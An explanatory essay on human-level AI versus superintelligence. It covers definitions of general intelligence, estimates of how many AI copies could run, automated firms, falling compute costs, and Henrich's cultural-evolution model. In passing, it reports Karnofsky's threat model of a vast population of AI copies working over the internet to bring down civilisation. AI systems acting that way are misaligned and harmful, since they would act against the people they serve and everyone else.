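# Does AI need to be smarter than the smartest humans to matter? Human-level AI, superintelligence and accumulated knowledge

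## What human-level AI, superintelligence and general intelligence mean

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person. Researchers and companies usually call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Many forecasters think superintelligence would transform the world and see human-level AI as a step towards it. Others think AI of ordinary ability would be enough to transform the world, because its operators could copy it, speed it up and pool what the copies learn. They often argue that people became powerful by building up knowledge over generations, while the individual brain hardly changed. Critics reply that greater intelligence would still be decisive, and that AI would not stay at the human level for long in any case.

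This dispute mixes two independent questions: whether AI progress could stop near human ability, and whether AI must exceed human ability before it matters much. Someone can expect AI to surpass human ability quickly and still think it will have changed the world enormously by the time it reaches human level. Another person can expect a long plateau near human level and fairly little change over the next few decades.

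*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes how AI could come to matter more without becoming smarter. They think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AIs working together. But they also consider a case that requires no further breakthroughs at the frontier, in which better chips and more efficient algorithms simply cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of four each year. A job that costs $1 billion in computing today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization", by analogy with what machines did to manual work. The arithmetic depends on the price trend lasting a decade, and they concede that people would still want the strongest model available in contests such as cyber-defence.

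### The gap between AGI and superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many things, since current models already are. Under this definition, a model's weak areas can keep it from being AGI no matter how strong it is elsewhere.

Their bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much higher than "smarter than any person". An ASI has to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of experts, about as many as in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat that group in a tenth of the time or less. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, but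 it is far from being an ASI because it does only that one task.

That leaves a wide range in the middle. An AI that performed at expert level in every field, but no higher, would fall within it. Such a system would have broader expertise than any living person, but a whole research field could still outperform it. Genewein and colleagues grant that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they don't give it a name. Much of the argument about whether AI must be "smarter than the smartest humans" is about this range, so the phrase means little unless the writer specifies whether the comparison is with one expert or with an organisation.

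Other definitions set different thresholds for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". A table in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a definition that requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, Musser quotes a Google vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, as saying that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence. These differences in meaning contribute to the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived. They also make it harder to discuss whether AGI would be enough, because if the word already means "better than the best humans", the definition almost settles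 the answer.

### Three ways to be superintelligent

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Its general definition of superintelligence, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, is any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. The definition does not specify how anyone might build such an intellect. Bostrom then distinguished three forms of superintelligence.

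A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example, repeated in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a computer emulation of a human brain running ten thousand times faster than the original. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. The word "current" means that the threshold depends on the date. Bostrom remarked that present-day humanity could pass for something close to a superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. His earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), used a definition that excluded companies and the scientific community.

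A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster would presumably still be unable to prove a theorem. The words "in practice" matter because a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computation by hand.

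*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares these three forms with ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better ones. In its example of how speed and numbers differ, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Numbers help most when the work can be split into parts. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so they differ in what they can do directly but perhaps not in what they can bring about in the end.

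Suppose a data centre runs a million fast copies of an AI with median human ability. Each copy is human-level AI, but together they might well be a speed or collective superintelligence, even measured against large organisations. One forecaster could say that human-level AI turned out to be enough, and another that it took superintelligence, even though they agree on everything about the data centre. The substantive disagreement is about whether minds better in quality than any human's, and not just faster or more numerous, would make a large further difference.

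### Three meanings of "general intelligence"

The oldest of these meanings comes from psychology. When a large group of people take tests of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial thinking and pattern-finding, those who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. Charles Spearman named this positive correlation the g factor (g for "general intelligence"), and psychologists can estimate a person's g from their scores on a varied set of tests. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) surveys this work before proposing a measure for machines. It describes a popular synthesis in which g sits at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it.

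The g factor describes how people differ from one another, and it applies poorly to machines. An IQ score places someone within a population whose average is set at 100. Legg and Hutter point out that this breaks down for machines, some of which might perform many orders of magnitude better than others. Machines also need not show the correlation between abilities that g summarizes in people. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, would have been useless if the rules had changed, while Kasparov would still have been a formidable player. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without consulting psychologists. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related complaint that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to assume, without discussing it at any length, that intelligence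 is a single dimension on which every agent could be ranked.

In AI, "general" more often refers to breadth, the range of tasks a system can handle. Breadth and level of skill can vary separately. Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. The best-known scheme for separating the two is "Levels of AGI", introduced in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It has one axis for performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and another for generality (how many tasks it does that well).

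| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | Name if the system is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | Competent AGI |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | Expert AGI |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | Exceptional AGI |
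| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | Artificial superintelligence |

A general system earns a level by reaching the threshold on most cognitive tasks, which must include learning new skills. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and what share a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high but short of 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to treating generality as a yes-or-no property and propose five grades instead.

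Genewein and colleagues say that their AGI, which matches the median human, corresponds to Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI". But Morris and colleagues take their percentiles only from adults who already have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of people literate and fluent in English. This hardly matters for small talk, but it matters for contract law or organic chemistry, where the median adult can do next to nothing and the median practitioner is a professional. An AI that matched the median practitioner in most fields would be well beyond a typical person, and most of the way into the unnamed band. The top levels also differ, because a Level 5 general system outperforms every individual, whereas Genewein and colleagues require their top level to outperform large groups of experts.

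The most abstract meaning of general intelligence is the Legg-Hutter score. Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and boiled them down to one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then made this exact. An environment is anything an agent can act on and receive observations and rewards from, such as a game, a puzzle or a market. The score of an agent π is

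Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024, one with a 20-bit description for about a millionth.

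The weighting towards simple environments follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter argue that ordinary intelligence tests already rely on this principle. For example, nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. The objection has some force because different weights could rank the same agents differently.

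Oddly, Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, below a trivial program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because the trivial program makes some progress in a great many environments. Nobody knows where a human would rank. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people, whose brains are so specialised for processing the human senses, might not rank very far above some learning algorithms. The score can't be computed exactly because K is uncomputable, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score only as a guide to thinking. It gives them a continuum up to a theoretical best possible agent, and the human level has no special place in the formula.

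### Ability and knowledge

All three meanings make it possible to confuse how good a mind is at working things out with how much it already knows. The psychologist Raymond Cattell called the first fluid intelligence, a flexible capacity to deal with new problems, and the second crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has picked up over time. An adolescent may have about as much fluid intelligence as an adult but will usually have less crystallised intelligence. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a quick learner ends up knowing more and knowledge makes many problems easier.

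Legg and Hutter call most intelligence tests "static" because they consist of one-off problems and don't measure how a person learns. Someone with a great capacity to learn but little schooling can therefore score poorly. AI systems can instead score too well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* recounts François Chollet's 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill, and that with enough training data a developer can give a system skill without any general power to reason. The Legg-Hutter score gives more weight to learning. Genewein and colleagues note that it is properly applied to a model's architecture and training procedure. A finished language model has already absorbed its training data, so one would have to compare it with an ideal agent given the same data.

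Fluid intelligence is close to what people in the AI debate mean by raw intelligence, an individual mind's ability to solve new and hard problems. But accumulated knowledge is broader than crystallised intelligence. It belongs to a population and includes books, tools and institutions, most of which no single member carries in their head.

### Why "human level" moves

If part of what people can do comes from books and tools, the human level is not fixed. The same person will solve more problems with a textbook and a computer than without them. Genewein and colleagues therefore call human performance a "moving target". In the extreme case, they argue, people with enough time could match an ASI at any task by inventing ASI and giving it the task. They limit people to 2010 technology to rule this out.

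Test designers face the same choice on a smaller scale when they decide whether the humans in a comparison should have tools, including AI-powered ones. Morris and colleagues leave the question open and suspect that the answer depends on the task. For instance, comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would reveal little about whether the car is safe enough, since few people will be driving that way. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the Levels scheme, finds that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance.

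People also revise what they count as intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit that Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* traces through chess, Go and the Turing test. A critic could keep changing that standard indefinitely, whereas the tool-aided baseline moves because people become more capable. Genewein and colleagues fix this baseline for ASI with their 2010 cut-off, but they define AGI relative to the median performance of "today's humans" and don't say which tools those humans may use. If the tools include a current AI model, each new release raises the level of performance that the next one must reach to count as AGI.

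## The case that human-level AI is enough

Training a large AI model takes far more computation than running it, so a developer that had just trained the first human-level AI would have enough computers to run a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He wanted to show that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent, but his estimate doesn't depend on the copies' goals and applies equally well to a forecast of cheap medicine and fast growth.

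### Counting the copies

The AI in the essay can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer could do. Karnofsky calculated the number of copies by dividing the computation spent on training by the computation one copy uses in a year. He adapted his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computation such an AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) for training and 10^14 FLOP per second to run one copy.

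10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time

10^16 ÷ (3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year) ≈ 320 million copy-years

Karnofsky rounds the 320 million copies to 300 million in a footnote and writes "several hundred million" in the text. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. The comparison with workers is conservative, because software can run through nights and weekends. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time job takes about 2,080 of them, so 320 million copies running continuously would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time employees.

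He treated this as a starting population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run AI on less of it, so he thought their number might quickly reach billions. This growth is much less certain than the division, because it depends on how much the copies can earn and how quickly their research produces results.

The more computing power it takes to train human-level AI, the more copies can run afterward, because the computers used for training can then run the AI. A training run ten times larger leaves ten times as many computers for this. This is why Karnofsky could say that a later arrival date would only raise his estimates of the number of copies. Those estimates would fall if each copy needed a lot of computing power to run.

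### Which inputs have dated

Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and finds that frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, a run would reach 10^30 FLOP a little under five years after Grok 4, around 2030. If a run the size of Grok 4's were enough for human-level AI, Karnofsky's formula would give only about 160,000 copies.

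The method behind his running cost is more out of date. In 2022 forecasters relied mostly on guesses about how much computation a brain does. Developers now run general-purpose models for hundreds of millions of people, so forecasters can start from the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day and converted this into workers in two ways. If people think at about 380 words a minute, each gets through some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and GPT-5's output matched the thinking of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to finish software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods to reach an estimate of 7 million, with a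 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The same hardware could run only about 100,000 workers if each needed 10^15 FLOP per second, a common estimate for the brain. Karnofsky's lower figure of 10^14 would give about 1.2 million, which is within the token-based range. So his estimate of the compute each worker needs may be a few times too high, and his population estimate too low. This holds only if human-level AI takes about as much compute to run as GPT-5, and it may well take more.

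He also counted only the computers from a single training run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, counted chips across the whole industry. They used the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, to project how many AI chips could be made from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range for the strongest models as 33 to 171 million agents at once.

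| Estimate | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Copies of the first human-level AI, running for a year on the computers that trained it | About 300 million |
| Epoch AI | Workers that OpenAI's hardware could match, on tasks GPT-5 could do | About 7 million |
| Li and Bye, strongest models | Agents running at once on chips from 2025–2027 | 33–171 million |
| Li and Bye, a cheaper Chinese model | The same | About 1.9 billion |

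The agents on the strongest models, running without a break, would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The hardware for a population as large as Karnofsky's could therefore exist most of a decade before 2036, although many companies would share it and slow data-centre construction could delay some of it.

Human-level AI workers do not exist yet. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Agent time therefore cannot yet be counted as labour in Karnofsky's sense.

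Other forecasters have reached similar numbers. *Counting AGIs* quotes the researcher Tom Davidson as expecting that a developer could run 30 million copies of GPT-6 in parallel. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents" soon after AGI, and then a tenfold increase in their speed. These forecasts all start from projections of the same growing stock of chips, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

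### Inside an automated firm

The second part of the case is that a large AI workforce could organise in ways people cannot. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (January 2025), developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. Patel gives only a 25% chance that it roughly describes how such firms will work. The essay's central claim is that forecasters pay too much attention to how smart each model will be and too little to what follows from its being digital.

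Copying is the simplest advantage. A firm today spends years finding and training good people, and loses their skill when they leave. An AI firm would pay for training once and spread the cost over thousands of copies, so it could afford to give a single model the equivalent of several doctorates and a detailed knowledge of the firm's own systems. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and put each copy on a different project. Patel thinks management would change even more than labour. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot supervise 200,000 people, but copies of an "AI Sundar" could fill all 30,000 middle-management posts and review every product decision. Managers and staff would then have the same goals, which is rare in a human company.

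In merging, a central model absorbs what each copy has learned from dealing with customers, writing code and making mistakes. Patel compares this with Tesla's self-driving software, which improves from the records of millions of drivers. People have to teach each other slowly, through speech and writing, so it can take decades to bring someone to the frontier of a field. Merging is the most speculative step. Developers have mostly frozen a model's parameters once training ends, and nobody has shown that a firm could combine the experience of a million copies doing different jobs without losing much of it.

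Once an AI can do a job, filling another post costs only the computing time, so a job's cost depends on how much computing it needs. A thousand excellent AI engineers might cost less than one decision that takes a great deal of computing. Patel imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on computing for the chief executive alone, to simulate how regulators and competitors would respond to each possible plan. For routine posts, the firm would use distillation, training a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce the relevant behaviour of a large one.

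The last advantage is that such firms could evolve. Patel takes this point from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people or their shared culture. An AI firm could start exact replicas of itself in new industries, keep the ones that made money and close the rest.

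Patel also sees limits. Internal plans can drift from what customers want, so the firm would still need profits and losses to correct it. Its managers would know nearly everything, while its shareholders would know hardly more than they do today. The conflict of interest that disappears inside the firm would then reappear, in a worse form, between the firm and its owners.

The choice of examples is a bigger weakness for the claim that *ordinary* ability is enough. Patel's copied workers are Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of the most accomplished engineers Google has employed, and Karnofsky compares his copies with unusually well-paid scientists, programmers and traders. A million copies of a median programmer might never build what a few engineers like Dean could. The essays make a strong case for AI that matches the best people, but a weaker one if it only matches a typical person.

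Genewein and colleagues list several advantages that an AI could have over people. It can read several books in seconds. More computing power lets it think faster or pursue more lines of thought at once, and its working memory can be far larger than a person's. It can move from one computer to another, and its operators can save, pause and duplicate it along with everything it remembers. Identical copies can also share the raw signals they learn from. All these advantages grow with computing power, so the gap would widen even though people would also gain from faster computers.

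They caution that shared experience may teach less than it seems to, because watching a recording of someone else's decisions can be a poor way to learn to make one's own. They also cite Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep and general ideas partly because they communicate so slowly that they have to compress what they know. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to compress what it knows. Patel has a similar worry, and suggests in a footnote that AI firms might deliberately keep their internal messages short.

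### Cheap cognitive work without breakthroughs

Genewein and colleagues also estimate how quickly the supply of AI work is growing. Each year, better chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three. These improvements multiply:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

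They round this down to tenfold annual growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In an independent count of hardware, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, close to the 3.75-fold that the first two factors imply. Multiplying 3.3 by the algorithmic factor of three gives almost exactly ten. The algorithmic factor is less certain, since some estimates put it at six.

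If effective compute grew tenfold a year for ten years, it would increase ten-billion-fold. For each AI instance that can run today, there could then be more instances than there are people. But the spending behind that growth can't keep rising 2.5-fold a year. AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and a decade of such growth would turn even $100 billion into roughly $950 trillion, several times the output of the world economy.

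Genewein and colleagues allow for this by dropping the spending factor. That leaves 1.5 × 3, or 4.5, which they round down to a fourfold yearly fall in computing cost for their scenario of cognitive industrialisation. Even if the trend lasted only five years, the same job would become about a thousand times cheaper. Prices have recently fallen faster. In results reported in *Economic impact of AI*, Emberson and Roodman found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, though price competition accounts for part of the drop.

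AI has already done the jobs in this scenario, but at great expense. For example, it has found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them, and translated a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues imagine almost anyone launching projects of that size for a few dollars. They expect suppliers to become interchangeable, like suppliers of electricity or steel. Companies might instead use the extra computing for research and simulations, or for larger models that cost more to run.

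Low prices help only with some tasks. More attempts don't help if a model fails every time. But if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts and a computer can check the answers, running it many times is a cheap and reliable way to get a correct one. Low prices therefore help more with programming and mathematics, where checking is often easy, than with work such as running a school.

### Effects that need less than human level

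If AI can change a great deal before it matches people at everything, "human level" may be the wrong threshold to watch. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone prefer the term "transformative AI", which Karnofsky used in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found his definition too vague and proposed three levels of transformation, since past technologies changed society to different extents. Nuclear weapons permanently changed relations between the great powers but had few other uses, electricity changed nearly every industry, and the industrial revolution changed the rate of economic growth. All these changes were practically irreversible, and none involved a machine that could think like a person.

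How capable AI needs to be depends on the effect. AI speeds up research as soon as it takes over time-consuming steps, well before it can do the whole job, although the steps left to people then limit the pace. A single human-level AI would add no more than one extra researcher, so any dramatic acceleration at that level would have to come from the number of copies, their speed, or abilities in which they already exceed people.

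AI has begun to affect the economy before reaching human level. *Economic impact of AI* reports that when Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults, one in five said AI now does work they once handed to a colleague or contractor. The best models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, but employers can use AI for part of a job even if it can't do the whole job. The survey didn't measure how much work has shifted to AI, and the change it found is much smaller than an industrial revolution.

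An AI that finds security flaws better than most experts could also do serious damage, even while it is still hopeless at many things a typical person does easily. Karnofsky sets a higher threshold, because his scenario requires AIs that can plan and develop technology about as well as people do, and that coordinate in large numbers. He asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

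An AI's lack of some human skill is reassuring only if the AI would need that skill to have the effect in question. In 2023 an amateur Go player repeatedly beat one of the strongest Go programs by slowly encircling its stones, which a human opponent would have noticed. The program could still beat any professional who didn't know this tactic.

### Could the economy absorb them?

Hundreds of millions of new workers are useful only if someone has work for them. Li and Bye treat demand as the main uncertainty in their forecast. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach an annual rate of roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if a fifth of the new computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. Unless revenue grows even faster than it has, there won't be buyers for some of the agents at those prices.

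So far, supply has fallen short of demand. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run agents still rose 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. A shortage at today's volume is only weak evidence that customers would buy many times more. But a revenue shortfall wouldn't prove that agents were idle, because if prices keep falling steeply, the same number of agents could be fully employed and earn far less.

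Even with enough money, organizations would struggle to put many AI workers to use quickly. A manager who received a million capable new staff tomorrow would have to decide what each should do, what they may access, and who checks their work. Patel argues that AIs would do the managing too, which is plausible for a firm that is automated from the start but less so for a hospital or a ministry. Clinical trials, factory construction and regulatory approval would also take time, however many people planned them. Organizations should absorb AI workers fastest where the whole job is done on a computer and errors are easy to catch.

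The effect of a digital workforce also depends on how many people already work in the field it enters. Epoch AI says its 7 million digital workers would be too few to cause explosive growth in the world economy, even if they could fully replace people, because the human workforce is hundreds of times larger. But the frontier AI labs employ only about 10,000 people, so if the digital workers all did AI research, they would far outnumber the human researchers.

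Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* raises an objection to that use. A lab has to divide its chips between running copies, training the next model and carrying out experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, and an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, the lab should run no copies and give the chips to experiments. That conclusion is too strong, because copies could still write code or find ways to learn more from each experiment. But the objection seriously weakens the claim that having many human-level copies is enough, since better ideas may be worth more in AI research than additional researchers. The objection is much weaker in accountancy or translation, where the worker's time is most of the cost.

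### Do identical copies add as much as different people?

A second factory making the same car doubles the number of cars produced, but a second team writing the same paper adds no knowledge. Trammell (2026) builds on this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Being identical doesn't limit copies that provide routine services, since copies of a good tax adviser can each take a different client. In research, though, copies have to find different things to do, and copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

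Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a group of near-identical models can be more than the sum of its members. Human groups gain from working in parallel and from specialising. AI groups today mostly get the first benefit, because their specialists are often the same general model with different instructions.

In his essay, Patel borrows the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's idea of the collective brain, in which a larger and better-connected population innovates faster, and concludes that millions of AIs would innovate very fast. But Henrich's populations are made up of different people with different experiences, while the AI firm Patel describes is efficient because it is, as nearly as possible, one mind with one plan. The closer it comes to this, the fewer independent ideas it should have, and the more likely it is to repeat one mistake everywhere.

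Trammell does not think the problem is permanent. Neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, so developers should eventually be able to build AI teams that are more varied than any human team. Copies are also easier to coordinate than people, because a new one can start with all the knowledge the others have. He expects that automation could bring a large but limited one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

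### When a crowd counts as a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues consider millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, and find it hard to argue that such a group would not be a superintelligence. If they are right, part of the dispute is over what the word "superintelligence" means.

Whether copies of a human-level AI could meet this definition depends partly on how fast they think. Suppose the expert group in the definition has 30,000 members, who put in 300,000 years of work over the decade. Karnofsky's 320 million copies could supply that many years of running time in about eight hours. But if each step of the problem depends on the one before, extra copies are little help, and copies that think at human speed might save time only by working through nights and weekends. To beat the experts by the required factor of ten, they would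 have to think faster or better. They would also have to match the experts' skill, which copies of a typical person would not.

So a vast population of AIs could fall well short of superintelligence on this definition. Three hundred million competent programmers, bookkeepers and translators, working at human speed and with no special ability to cooperate, would do worse than a good research institute on many hard problems. But there would still be about three times as many of them as there are knowledge workers in the United States.

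## The case that knowledge, not brainpower, made humans powerful

The idea of the collective brain, which Patel borrowed for his AI firms, comes from research on why humans became so powerful. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that people owe most of their power to know-how that they learn from one another and inherit from earlier generations. They largely reject the familiar explanation that people are much better than other animals at working things out for themselves. In their view, the human brain grew mainly because larger brains could absorb more of this accumulated know-how.

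Henrich often illustrates the point with European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia. He told Harvard Magazine that they often could not find food, travel or make clothes in places where local people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers had normal human brains, but they had grown up learning skills suited to other places. These cases are good evidence that intelligence can't quickly replace local knowledge, but weaker evidence about what a group of clever newcomers could work out over several years with enough to eat.

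### Cumulative culture and the collective brain

Cumulative culture is the process by which each generation learns from the last and improves on what it learned, until no individual could reinvent the result. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) gives the example of the bone-tipped arrows that hunters made in Tierra del Fuego. Making one took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. Four of the tools were used only to make arrows. A small mistake in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers could ruin the arrow, so even a very clever person starting from nothing would be unlikely to arrive at the design in one lifetime.

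A collective brain is a population of connected minds that accumulates knowledge in this way. Henrich and Muthukrishna expect its rate of innovation to depend on its size, how connected its members are, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how differently they think. A larger population has more ideas and is less likely to lose a rare skill when a few experts die. Connections allow people to combine ideas from different places. But too much connection can slow progress, because everyone may adopt the same early solution and stop exploring others. For example, electric cars made up more than a third of the cars built in the United States in 1900, but after Ford's Model T arrived in 1908, they largely vanished from American roads for a century.

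On this view, individual inventors matter less than people usually suppose. *Innovation in the collective brain*, an earlier paper by Muthukrishna and Henrich, identifies luck, the recombination of existing ideas, and small improvements as the main sources of innovation. Muthukrishna put it more bluntly in LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), advising would-be innovators that it is better to be social than smart. He and Henrich point out that calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection each had more than one inventor, which suggests that the ideas behind them were already in circulation. This argument is weaker than it looks, because although calculus did not depend on Newton in particular, its other inventor was Leibniz, so the example gives no reason to think that people of ordinary ability would have invented it.

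Patents provide better evidence. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite research finding that patents per person doubled in American counties in the two decades after a railway arrived. Railways also brought money and customers, so better communication may explain only part of the increase. A 1924 law that restricted immigration from eastern and southern Europe provides a cleaner test. In the 36 fields where eastern Europeans had been contributing, patenting fell by two-thirds afterwards. Native-born Americans' patenting fell by 62%, although the law restricted only immigrants.

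Inherited knowledge also changes what one person can work out alone. Some societies had no exact number words above three. A schoolchild who has learned fractions and Hindu-Arabic numerals can solve problems that the most capable people in many earlier societies could not have solved. Henrich and Muthukrishna call such inventions "thinking tools".

### How imperfect copying can improve a skill

Suppose a village depends on fishing nets. Young people try to copy whoever makes the best ones. Most of their nets are worse than the original, because they can see the finished net but not every habit and judgement behind it. A few are better, because of a lucky mistake or an experiment that worked. The next generation copies one of those few and so starts from a higher standard, even if nobody understands why the improved net catches more fish.

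The outcome depends on whether the rare improvements outweigh the ordinary losses. Henrich calculated this in a 2004 paper. He supposes that each generation has N people, who all learn a skill by copying the best practitioner of the previous generation. The copying loss, a, is the amount by which the most common result falls short of the original, and b measures how widely the learners' results are spread. He assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail at the upper end.

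The best practitioner is ahead of the average in their own generation. This lead is greater in a large group, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. With a Gumbel distribution the lead averages b × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The learners then lose some of it. Their most common result is a below the original, but the few very good copies in the long tail raise the average by 0.577b, so the average loss is a − 0.577b. Subtracting the loss from the lead gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

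b × ln N − (a − 0.577b) = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when this comes to zero, which happens at a critical population of

N = e^(a/b − 0.577)

If a is seven times b, the exponent is 6.423 and the critical population is about 616. Each generation is on average worse at the skill than the one before if there are fewer learners than that, and better if there are more. The table shows the change per generation, in units of b, for this skill and for one that is slightly harder to copy.

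| Number of learners | Easier skill (a/b = 7) | Harder skill (a/b = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.82 | −2.82 |
| 616 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |

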